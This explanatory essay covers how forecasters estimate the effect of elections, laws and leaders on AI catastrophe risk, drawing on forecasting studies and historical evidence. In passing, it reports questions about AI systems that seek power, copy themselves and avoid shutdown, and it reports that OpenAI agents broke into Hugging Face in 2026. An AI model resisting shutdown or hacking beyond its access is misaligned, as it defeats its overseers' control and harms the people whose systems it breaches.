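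Conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and get their money back if some other event doesn't happen, have the same weaknesses as observational studies, as dynomight warns in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which criticises the proposal to choose policies by such markets, illustrates this with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself does little. A bettor should still pay less for a bet on someone's death if that person has high vitamin D. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* uses the 2016 US presidential election to construct a case in which a society that trusts conditional market prices makes the wrong choice.

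Forecasters can do better by picturing the world on the morning of the vote, with everything that had happened up to then, and supposing that the result depends on whether one legislator's train is late. They can then estimate how the risk would differ between the two results. Statisticians write the probability of a catastrophe if the law is passed in this way as P(catastrophe | do(law)), where "do" means that someone brings the law about from outside, without changing whatever would normally cause it.

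A forecaster must allow everything that follows from the vote to change. If she assumed that companies would spend the same on safety with or without the law, she would leave out one of the main ways the law could work. Even a well-worded question gets only her opinion about cause and effect, and she may find it hard to ignore what she would normally infer from the law's passage.

### What randomness adds

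The late train is useful because it is unrelated to how dangerous AI is. Researchers can create the same conditions with a lottery. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a design for betting on whether scientific findings will hold up when there is money to repeat only a few of the studies. Each study might have a 5% chance of selection, and the organisers would multiply the winnings on those selected by 20. Bettors then have reason to think carefully about every study, and because the draw is random, selection is unrelated to a study's quality.

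A government could use a lottery to decide which AI developers get surprise inspections, then compare how many security flaws the inspected and uninspected developers fixed. It couldn't wait for a catastrophe to compare the groups, so the experiment would measure only an intermediate step. Someone would still have to estimate how much fixing those flaws changes the risk of a catastrophe. This method can't be used for elections, because their winners can't be chosen at random.

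Researchers study very close elections and the unexpected deaths of leaders in office because chance plays a large part in these events. When a few hundred votes decide a race, the outcome is nearly random. But the winner also brings a party, advisers and a set of promises, so comparing the results of close races measures the combined effect of all these and cannot isolate the effect of an AI policy. Estimating an average effect also requires many such cases, and a single election, however close, provides only one.

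### A chain of factors

Without comparable past cases, a forecaster can divide the path from event to catastrophe into steps and estimate each one:

effect = *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*.

Here *a* is how much the event raises the chance of a policy, *b* is how much the policy raises the chance that developers act differently, *c* is how much this change lowers the chance of losing control, and *d* is the chance that a loss of control avoided in this way would have ended in catastrophe. If an election raises the chance of mandatory safety tests from 30% to 50%, *a* is 0.2. With illustrative values of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2 for *b*, *c* and *d*, the product is 0.001, which means the risk of catastrophe falls by 10 basis points.

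Each factor has to describe what happens given the steps before it. For example, tests might mostly catch clumsy systems that would have done little harm. In that case, *d* is lower for the losses of control that tests prevent than for losses of control in general, and a forecaster who used the general figure would overstate the effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential catastrophe into irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction. It similarly warns that one cannot generally multiply their separate probabilities to get the overall risk, because the paper does not assume that these outcomes are conditionally independent.

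The factors must also refer to the same outcome. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* notes that some studies of existential hazards estimate the chance of extinction, while others estimate the chance of civilisational collapse or a global catastrophe. If a forecaster takes *c* from a study of one outcome and *d* from a study of another, their product may not be a valid estimate for either outcome.

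A chain covers only one route from an event to the risk. The same election might also affect export controls or relations with China, and each would need its own chain. Some chains have more steps. A candidate for Congress, for example, has to win a seat and then persuade colleagues before any policy changes. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, observed that extra details make a scenario seem more likely by making it more vivid, although each one makes it less likely. Ord gave the example of two independent disasters. If each has a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is one in 10,000.

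Errors accumulate when the factors are multiplied. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that each factor lies within a tenfold range, from about a third of her best guess to about three times it. A common way to represent this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve. On a scale of powers of ten, the 90% interval for one factor is 1 unit wide. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the interval for the product of four factors is √4 = 2 units wide, which is a factor of 100. An estimate of 10 basis points would then have a 90% interval from 1 to 100 basis points.

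The average of that distribution is well above its middle. Each factor has a standard deviation of about 0.70 in natural logarithms, and the product of four has one of about 1.40. For a lognormal distribution,

mean / median = exp(*σ*² / 2) = exp(1.40² / 2) ≈ 2.7,

so the expected effect is about 27 basis points, although the forecaster thinks the true effect is as likely to be below 10 as above it. A few cases in which every step goes well account for much of the average. People who multiply their best guesses and call the result an expected value will therefore understate it. The approximation fails for factors close to 1, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

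The hundredfold range also depends on the errors being independent. Someone who trusts governments too much might overestimate every factor in the chain. If all four errors were perfectly correlated, the range would be 10,000-fold.

### Substitution, persistence and sign

The estimate of 10 basis points still needs three adjustments. One is for substitution, the chance that something else would have had the same effect. The factor *a* already accounts for the chance that the tests would have become law anyway, so this adjustment should cover only other substitutes. For example, state laws or insurers might have made developers test their models without a national law. If there is a 40% chance of an equally good substitute, the effect falls to 6 basis points. If the substitute would have come later, only the reduction in risk during the years before it counts as the event's effect. If it would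 have been better than the tests, the event did harm by displacing it.

The chain also rests on the assumption that the tests will still be in force when dangerous systems arrive. A law with a 20% chance of repeal each year has about a 51% chance of lasting three years and an 11% chance of lasting ten. If the dangerous period has a 10% chance of starting each year, the chance that it starts before the repeal is roughly 10 / (10 + 20), or one third. That reduces the estimate to 2 basis points. Some effects outlast the law, since engineers who have learned to run a good safety test may keep running it. Others end sooner, for example if officials stop enforcing the rules.

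So far the calculation has assumed that the tests help. They might instead make officials take a passed test as proof of safety. If there is a 60% chance that the tests remove 2 basis points of risk and a 40% chance that they add 2, the expected reduction is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 basis points.

In this example, improving the estimate of the effect's sign is more useful than improving the estimate of its size. Doubling both the possible benefit and the possible harm raises the expected reduction from 0.4 to 0.8 basis points, but increasing the chance that the tests help from 60% to 80% raises it to 1.2. If the chance stays at 60% but the harm would be 3 basis points instead of 2, the expected reduction is zero. People can also disagree greatly about an event whose expected effect is small. If someone could find out the sign in advance and would drop the tests if they were harmful, they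 would expect a reduction of 1.2 basis points instead of 0.4.

The baseline level of risk also matters. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he would hesitate to tamper with supervolcanoes, because humanity's long survival shows that the natural risk is very low and a mistake could raise it. People who think AI risk is tiny can make the same argument against ambitious AI policy.

### Are the numbers worth anything?

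A sceptic could fairly say that every number in these chains is invented. *A Critique of The Precipice* makes this objection to Ord's estimates. There is little relevant data on unprecedented risks, nobody gets regular feedback on such forecasts, and the critique finds no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. Its four authors could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none, since a number can also create false confidence. They suggest putting some effort into resilience, such as secure supplies of food and water, which would help against many threats even if their probabilities are unknown.

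Toby Ord estimated about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. The post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* says it is unclear exactly which kinds of AI disaster he meant to include, and raises the question of whether he implied more precision than he should have.

Better science may not soon settle whether AI would cause human extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) points out that nobody should test the hypothesis by experiment, and that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI. The paper also sets out conditions that a theoretical model would have to meet to test one argument for extinction, which holds that almost any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it far enough. For example, the AI in the model would have to be able to dismantle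 almost anything around it, and the designers could not simply label some of its actions harmful. For a rigorous answer, the model would also have to be simple enough for experts to work out the AI's best strategy. Meeting all the conditions at once may be so hard that current scientific methods could not detect the danger even if it were real.

These objections are good reasons to distrust a figure such as 0.4 basis points, but weaker reasons to stop estimating, because people have to choose anyway. A donor who funds a campaign for one AI bill and ignores another is acting as if the first will do more good for the money. Her choice depends on guesses about whether the bill will pass and what companies will do, and other people can correct those guesses only if she shares them. A lawyer might tell her that the bill is unenforceable, or an engineer that the tests are easy to pass. *The promise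 of conditional forecasting* recommends that people who disagree put their own probabilities into each other's models, to find out whether they differ about the numbers or about which events matter.

Often the donor doesn't need the exact size of an effect. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that a good decision depends on ranking the options correctly, which is possible even with inaccurate estimates of their effects. Ranking is easier when the options share uncertain factors. Suppose that two bills would require the same tests and differ only in how likely the donor's money is to get them passed. Then *b*, *c* and *d* are the same for both bills and cancel out when she compares them. If each factor is again uncertain to within a tenfold range, the 90% interval for the ratio of the two effects spans a factor of about 26, compared with about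 670 if the bills shared no factors. She would still need the absolute size, with all its uncertainty, to decide whether to spend the money on AI policy or on something else.

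## Which events do forecasters say would change their estimates?

People who forecast AI risk mostly say that disasters, dangerous behaviour by AI systems and results in alignment research would change their estimates. They mention laws, treaties and elections less often. Most of the evidence comes from two small studies by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute ran them to find informative questions, not to measure how a government's decision would affect the risk.

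### Turning interviews into questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the events that would be most informative about the long-run risk from AI. A conditional tree is a diagram that links earlier events to a final outcome and records how much each event would change the outcome's probability. The outcome in this study was human extinction, which counted as having happened if AI helped reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100.

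In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their own probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, 2050 or 2070, and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, though they never finished wording some of them.

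The choice of interviewees and the format of the interviews both affected the list. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk above 10%. Interviewers normally asked for signs of rising risk and only occasionally for signs of falling risk, for example when someone's starting estimate was extremely high. So interviewees had little reason to mention a treaty or testing law that might make AI safer.

Eight superforecasters then screened the questions, spending about a minute on each. In the main survey, they spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, two of which came from the forecasting site Metaculus. Seven of them later rated ten more questions, most of which were popular ones from forecasting sites. Eleven experts also took part in the main survey, but each answered only three or six questions, so every question had four to six expert ratings. On average, the superforecasters put the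 risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

### How value of information works

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer. An event scores highly if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the estimate a lot. If *r* is the forecaster's baseline and *p* is the new estimate after learning the answer, the distance between them is

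*D*(*p*) = *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is its average over the two possible answers:

value = (chance of the event) × *D*(estimate if it happens) + (chance of no event) × *D*(estimate if it does not).

Someone who is almost certain that AI will not cause extinction has little left to learn, so their scores are always tiny. To compare people with different baselines, McCaslin and colleagues divide each score by the most that person could learn, which is what an oracle would teach them by revealing whether extinction will happen:

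maximum = −*r* ln *r* − (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*).

The result is called the "percentage of maximum". A score of 5% means that learning the answer would remove, on average, a twentieth of the person's uncertainty about extinction.

One superforecaster's answers produced an unusually high score. This person initially put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. They then considered a scenario in which AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030. They gave the scenario only a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of extinction to 10%. For the probability-weighted average to remain 0.1%, their estimate if the scenario did not happen had to be about 0.05%.

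| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| New estimate of extinction | 10% | 0.05% |
| Distance from the baseline, *D* | 0.367 | 0.00015 |
| Chance × distance | 0.00183 | 0.00015 |

The value of information is 0.00183 + 0.00015 = 0.00198, which is 25% of the maximum for a baseline of 0.1% (0.00791). Nearly all of this value comes from an event that this person thought would almost certainly not happen.

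### What scored highest

The scores below are averages across the superforecasters. The multiplier is the average ratio of a person's new estimate to their old one if the event happens.

| Event | Score | Chance | Multiplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI causes over a million deaths that nobody intended, and the world responds ineffectually (by 2050) | 6.34% | 6% | 23 |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics (by 2030) | 3.55% | 16% | 13 |
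| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | 1.68% | 33% | 2.5 |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power (by 2050) | 1.59% | 38% | 2.4 |
| Experts think small groups will be able to make extinction-level pathogens (by 2030) | 1.37% | 39% | 1.9 |
| The United States limits computing capacity (by 2050) | 0.13% | not reported | not reported |

The order of this list is not reliable. The person in the worked example accounts for most of the 3.55%, and the other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5% on the same question. The deaths question also ranks first because of one forecaster's strong opinion. The researchers had dropped that question at the screening stage, where they ranked questions by the median, and restored it for the later survey. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference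 between any two questions.

Many answers also changed when people took more time. In the one-minute round, every superforecaster gave deep learning revenue a score of zero, but in the longer survey it came second among the questions for 2030. Across all the 2030 questions, quick and slow scores had almost no correlation (0.03). Scores for the later dates were much more stable.

There is better evidence that the interviews produced more useful questions than forecasting sites do. Interview questions for 2030 scored nine times as high on average as popular questions from those sites, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.025). But people on those sites aren't trying to learn about extinction. They choose questions that interest them, such as whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess.

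The superforecasters also considered combinations of events. Their average estimate would rise from 0.94% to 6.21% if experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible and AI then caused mass deaths with an ineffectual response. It would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if the power-seeking system and the mass exclusion from basic services also occurred. If none of the four events occurred, it would fall to about 0.3 times its starting level.

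The experts gave their highest score, 14.71%, to the possibility that by 2070 nobody has built a highly capable AI system that researchers trust to be aligned. They also found questions for 2050 and 2070 far more informative, with an average score of 5.9%, compared with 0.63% for 2030 questions. Most political events that people can influence today would happen by 2030, so these experts would probably give them low scores whatever their subject.

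### Questions about governments

A few of the questions that forecasters rated have a political element, but none of the full set of 75 is about a particular bill, an AI safety institute or which party wins an election.

| Event | Superforecasters' score | Their chance and multiplier | Experts' score | Their chance and multiplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment looks hard, spending is high and Congress pays little attention (by 2070) | 0.54% | 38%, ×1.3 | 10.19% | 19%, ×4.2 |
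| AI enters nuclear launch systems, or becomes a main worry of nuclear experts (by 2030) | 0.68% | 18%, ×1.5 | not rated | not rated |
| AI arms race with no clear winner (by 2030) | 0.26% | 39%, ×1.0 | 0.37% | 38%, ×1.1 |
| Charity, honest government or democracy declines sharply (by 2050) | 0.26% | 31%, ×1.0 | 0.25% | 43%, ×0.9 |
| The United States limits computing capacity (by 2050) | 0.13% | not reported | not rated | not rated |
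| Americans see AI as a bigger existential risk than climate change (by the end of 2028) | 0.12% | not reported | not rated | not rated |

Political neglect may matter less than the experts' 10.19% suggests. For this event to count, a panel of experts must also strongly agree that alignment appears difficult and that most economically useful AI systems would be dangerous, and that news alone would alarm almost anyone. The high score also partly reflects which experts happened to rate the question. When McCaslin and colleagues compared each person's rating with that person's other ratings, this question came out about average.

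The question about mass deaths has the same problem. The response counts as ineffectual if a panel thinks it cut the chance of a repeat within three years by less than 10%. To learn how much the response matters, the researchers would also have needed an estimate for a world where AI killed a million people and governments then responded effectively.

The arms race question could resolve as "yes" without any government action, because heavy private investment would be enough as long as no technology company was far ahead of the rest. The question on computing capacity is also a poor measure of AI regulation. It asks about legal limits on how much computing power a person or company may have. A county ordinance could meet that condition, but a federal law requiring a licence for every frontier model would not. The restrictions on data centres that American voters approved in November 2026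 probably do not count unless they cap computing capacity.

Some experts suggested events closer to real policy, but none of these reached the main survey:

- By 2050 an international body that includes the United States and China promotes and verifies AI standards, with a budget of at least $20 million and leaders who understand the risk.
- American and Chinese researchers rarely work together, and one of the countries restricts chip exports to the other for more than ten years between 2030 and 2050.
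- A single American programme for AI research receives at least 0.5% of federal spending over four years, in what historians later call an AI race.
- A US president believes at least two of the ten most popular or influential conspiracy theories.

Another expert proposed "no progress on AI discourse/regulation by 2030". The finished question covered private investment in AI and public opinion about it, but not regulation. A further suggestion, that the world would fail to regulate powerful AI adequately by 2040, never became a finished question. Forecasting questions need an answer that everyone can check, and it is easier to check how much companies have invested than whether regulation is adequate.

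Under the institute's plan for such research, researchers first find good questions and then, in a separate step, ask which policies would reduce risk and at what cost. So it is not surprising that the study gives little help in choosing between two bills.

### Why a low score can hide a large effect

An event may score low because the forecaster thinks it is very unlikely. In the worked example, if the superforecaster had given the event a 0.01% chance instead of 0.5%, the score would have dropped from 25% to about 0.5%, even though the event would still have multiplied their estimate of extinction by 100. Most of the low scores for political questions have a different explanation, which is that the superforecasters thought the events would not change their estimates much. They gave these events chances of 18% to 39% where the study reports a probability. The study does not report one for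 limits on computing capacity, so either explanation is possible there.

The formula also gives low scores to moderate changes, because the score rises roughly with the square of the change. For example, someone with a baseline of 20% might think a bill has an even chance of passing, and that the risk would be 18% if it passes and 22% if it doesn't. If the bill causes the whole difference, it lowers the risk by 400 basis points, which would be extraordinary for a single law. But the question of whether it passes scores only 0.25%, the same as the experts gave to a decline in social institutions. At a baseline of 0.1%, a bill that made the same proportional difference would score about 0.06%, or half the score for limits on computing capacity.

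Value of information therefore helps in choosing which events to watch, but it is a poor guide to what to do. A legislator deciding how to vote wants to know how much the bill would reduce the risk. A 400-point reduction is worth having even if news of the vote would leave forecasters almost as uncertain about whether humanity will survive.

An event that would reduce the risk can also change estimates only slightly if it would be a sign of danger too, as limits on computing power might be. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask people to separate an event's effects from what it would reveal, so none of their multipliers measures only the event's causal effect.

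Whether an event raises or lowers forecasters' estimates can depend on the political response they expect. On average, the experts said their estimate of the risk of extinction would nearly double if AI systems shut people out of basic services. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a warning shot might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and suggested that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. In the institute's other study, a similar group said a series of warning shots that killed many people or did great damage would lower their estimate, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

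### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 were concerned about AI, most of them recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued online, met in pairs on video calls and tried to summarise each other's views.

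The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that would be answered by 2030. The researchers chose 33 of about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts, and participants then spent about an hour on each of the best four.

The groups barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. Each side could state the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed.

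One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them more. The concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and concerned forecaster only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

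Otherwise, the most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Both groups found it highly informative to imagine that other people in their own group had changed their minds. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress made little difference to either group.

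Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists shutdown. A worried person might imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines something harmless that only technically counts. Forecasts about policy would have the same problem, since "Congress passes an AI safety law" could mean a licensing system to one person and a reporting form to another.

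The study's best evidence about politics came from participants' explanations of why their estimates had changed. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited policy responses. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and concluding that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt rules that would meaningfully reduce the risk.

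These changes are large, between 300 and 3,000 basis points, but they come from three people describing their own reasoning. They also reflect a broad shift in attention, or in the last case more thought, rather than a single decision that a government might easily have made differently. The third participant's expectation has been about half right so far, since the European Union has adopted binding rules but American federal policy remains mostly voluntary.

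The groups disagreed less about the longer term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through extinction, population collapse or very low well-being. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, whereas the median sceptic said 2450. A sceptic might therefore think that a good AI law matters a great deal but expect it to have almost no effect on the risk before 2100.

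The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI. One sceptic wrote that AI experts "understate the likely extent of guardrails". Some sceptics had therefore already assumed in their low estimates that safety measures would work.

### What has happened since

By late 2026, none of the questions that forecasters rated in *Conditional Trees* had reached its deadline. The first deadline is in June 2027, for the question of whether OpenAI has announced that it has solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. Other questions can resolve yes before their deadlines, and one may already have met its conditions. The power-seeking question resolves yes if developers try to disable a system that cost at least $5 million after it hacks on its own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the answer may depend only on whether OpenAI's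 response amounts to trying to disable the system.

If the mass break-in counts as the event forecasters were asked about, the multipliers in the study may be too low. The superforecasters gave the event a 38% chance by 2050 and said it would make them 2.4 times as worried on average. An incident 24 years before the deadline suggests faster progress than one in the 2040s. The question also covers a system that only opens a bank account by itself, and the forecasters may have had something milder in mind than a mass break-in.

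Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, so anyone answering the same questions now might expect dangerous systems sooner and weigh a law or an election in the next few years differently.

Nobody yet knows whether forecasters change their minds as they predict. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again as the 2030 questions resolve. Some have already changed their estimates. Between July 2023 and the survey of combined events in early 2024, one superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, either because of events in the meantime or because they had thought through more scenarios. Both estimates roughly quadrupled. For 13 of the 15 events with a reported multiplier, the superforecasters expected a smaller change on average.

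## What does history show about the effect of leaders, elections and new agencies?

Historians and economists have fairly good evidence on how much leaders, elections and agencies change what a country does, although none of it is about AI. The most reliable studies use events decided by chance, such as a leader's heart attack, an assassin's missed shot or a very close election.

### Leaders who died in office

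Voters often throw out a government during a recession, so a recovery under the next government may have nothing to do with the change. To avoid this problem, *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studies national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since such deaths rarely have anything to do with the economy. Its data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 77 died this way. For the 57 deaths with usable growth figures, the paper compares average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after it.

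Growth varies a lot anyway, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times. The variance of the change was 31% higher than normal. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, this implies that one standard deviation of leader quality is worth

6.0 × √(0.312 / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year,

where 6.0 is the standard deviation of annual growth in these countries, in percentage points, and 5 is the number of years in each period. This is a large effect. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% bigger after a decade.

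The statistical evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, changes this large would appear about 6% of the time by one test and 2% by another. Jones and Olken also ran the tests on dates five and six years before the deaths and found nothing unusual, as expected if the deaths caused the changes.

On average, though, growth did not change after a leader died. Some countries lost a good leader and others a bad one, and neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. An event can therefore have a large effect even when nobody can predict whether it will help.

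The effect was larger in autocracies, where it came to 2.1 points a year across 29 deaths. It was strongest under autocrats who ruled without political parties, although that group had only nine leaders. The researchers found no effect across 22 deaths in democracies. They think parties, legislatures and elections limit what a democratic leader can do.

The result in democracies may have another cause. When a president or prime minister dies, the successor often comes from the same party and keeps most of the same policies. Jones and Olken acknowledge that their test cannot detect the influence of leaders who resemble their successors. The result is therefore weak evidence about elections, which can replace a leader with an opponent.

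Later studies disagree about whether leaders matter more in autocracies. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test that they consider more reliable and also found significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated each leader's contribution and found that few contributions were statistically significant. Leaders of non-democratic countries were no more likely to have a significant contribution than democratic leaders.

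Leaders can differ a lot in quality even if nobody can tell which ones were good. Suppose annual growth varies by 6 points for reasons unrelated to the leader, and independently from year to year. Luck then moves the average over a four-year term by about 6 / √4 = 3 points, twice the spread in leader quality. The share of the variation between terms that comes from leaders is

1.5² / (1.5² + 3²) = 20%.

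If a country grew 5 percentage points faster than usual during a leader's term, the best guess is that the leader added only 1 point. *Leader Value Added* similarly says that the 2005 study showed that leaders matter but revealed little about any particular leader. A president's record on AI risk would be even harder to judge, because if the risk per term is small, a term will probably end without a catastrophe whether the government is careful or careless.

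Jones and Olken also looked for effects on policy. Inflation changed after autocrats died, but they found no convincing change in trade policy or government spending. They also found no convincing change in wars, though wars are rare enough that they might have missed one.

### Assassins who missed

In November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin and he had to catch a train. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, used such luck to study how assassinations affect political institutions and war. They searched newspapers for attempts on the lives of national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found 298. In 251 of these, the assassin fired a gun, set off a bomb or used some other weapon, and 59 leaders died. Before the attempts, countries where the leader died were similar to those where the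 leader survived on seven of the eight measures the researchers checked. They differed in population, but one such difference in eight could easily be chance.

Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an assassin tried and failed. The gap was about 19 points after ten years but considerably smaller after twenty. Killing a democratic leader did not change a country's institutions.

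The 13 points are the difference between successful and failed attempts, but a failed attempt can also have effects, for instance if the surviving autocrat arrests his opponents. To estimate the effects of success and failure separately, Jones and Olken compared years with attempts to similar years without any. This is less reliable, because the timing of attempts is not random. Most of the difference seemed to come from the autocrats' deaths, but failed attempts may have made democracy slightly less likely. Since about three in four attempts fail, the two effects roughly offset each other, so an attempt on an autocrat's life made the country's future less predictable without making democracy much more likely on average.

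The results on war are weaker. A leader's survival or death made no difference to whether a new war began. Killing a leader seemed to make small conflicts 33 percentage points more likely to intensify and large ones 25 percentage points less likely to continue, but the statistical evidence for both effects was weak. If both effects are real, an average across all wars would hide them because they go in opposite directions. The effect of a political event on AI risk could similarly depend on circumstances, such as whether two countries are already racing to build more capable systems.

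### Close elections

Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, examined 915 US House races between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat received between 48% and 52% of the two-party vote. They measured the winners' later votes in Congress on a scale from 0 to 100, based on about 20 prominent votes per two-year term, with higher scores for more liberal records.

Democrats who narrowly won their districts scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans who narrowly won theirs. The two groups of districts were similar in income, education and region, and their previous representatives had voted similarly.

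The study also tested whether the threat of losing pushes politicians towards the centre. A party that narrowly won a seat was 48 percentage points more likely to win it next time. If candidates ignored that advantage and simply voted as they preferred, the expected gap in the following term would be

0.48 × 47.6 ≈ 22.8 points.

The actual gap was 21.2 points, which is not statistically different. So there was no sign that candidates in a weak position had moderated their views to win. Lee and colleagues conclude that voters in these races mostly chose between two politicians whose positions were already fixed. *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”* (Button, 2018) got the same results with newer methods and elections up to 2012.

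*How Do Voters Matter?* examines the redrawing of district boundaries in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s and reaches a different conclusion. When a district gained Democratic voters, it became more likely to elect a Democrat, and individual representatives also voted further to the left. If representatives respond to their districts, campaigners who want Congress to act on AI can influence them by persuading voters. Otherwise, the campaigners would have to help elect someone else.

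Even the gap of 47.6 points is for one member in a chamber of 435, and it does not measure how many laws would change. It also comes from issues that divided the parties from each other, so a bill on AI testing that divided members within each party would produce a smaller gap.

Local elections matter less. *Do Political Parties Matter?* (Ferreira and Gyourko) applied the same method to American mayors and found that a mayor's party did not affect the size of city government, how it divided its spending or the crime rate. A later study, *Does Political Partisanship Affect Housing Supply?* (Ferreira and Gyourko, 2023), found no effect on the supply of homes either, even though politics had become more partisan.

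Mayors of either party may behave alike because residents can leave a badly run city. Dippel (2019), in *Political Parties Do Matter in U.S. Cities*, tested this explanation on pensions that cities had promised without setting aside the money. These debts are hard for taxpayers to see, so they give residents little reason to leave. Using narrow races from 1962 to 2014, Dippel found that these unfunded benefits grew faster under Democratic mayors. The finding suggests that a mayor's party matters more when a small group benefits and the public does not notice the cost.

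National AI policy is more like those pensions than like street repairs. Few voters can tell whether a company tested a model properly, and hardly anyone will emigrate because of AI policy. The results for mayors are therefore weak evidence that a national election cannot affect AI risk. They may be a better guide to state governments, since a developer that dislikes one state's rules can build its next data centre in another.

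### Critical junctures

Averages over dozens of leaders' deaths or hundreds of elections may miss the effects of rare periods that political scientists call critical junctures. In a 2007 article, Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen define these as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. In ordinary times, existing laws, organisations and habits leave officials little room, and opponents can often reverse an unusual decision. These limits loosen during a critical juncture. Whatever officials set up then acquires staff, money and supporters, and becomes harder to undo.

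To distinguish a critical juncture from any other event that came before a big change, a historian has to show that the people in charge could realistically have chosen another option, and that it would have led to a different outcome. Drafts, minutes and close votes can help show this. The effects must also last much longer than the period in which the choice was made. For example, if three months of negotiation settle how a country regulates an industry for 30 years, the effects last 120 times as long as the negotiation.

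Capoccia and Kelemen count a period as a critical juncture if reform was a real possibility, even if the old system survived. This is useful for studying AI policy because a vetoed bill or a failed treaty may have mattered as much as one that succeeded. They also define a juncture in relation to a particular outcome, so the same few months could be decisive for a regulator but not for the rest of the government.

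### After Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry gained new safety institutions after a frightening accident. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation got out. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had also misjudged the water level at first, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

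A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny put much of the blame on training, management and the attitudes of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. The government kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more authority. The NRC then required better training, clearer control-room instruments and proper emergency plans, and stationed its own inspectors at every plant.

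The power companies also set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. It sends teams to inspect and grade plants, and circulates reports of mishaps so other operators can learn from them. INPO has no legal power to close a plant. Its influence comes from the other companies, whose executives know that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

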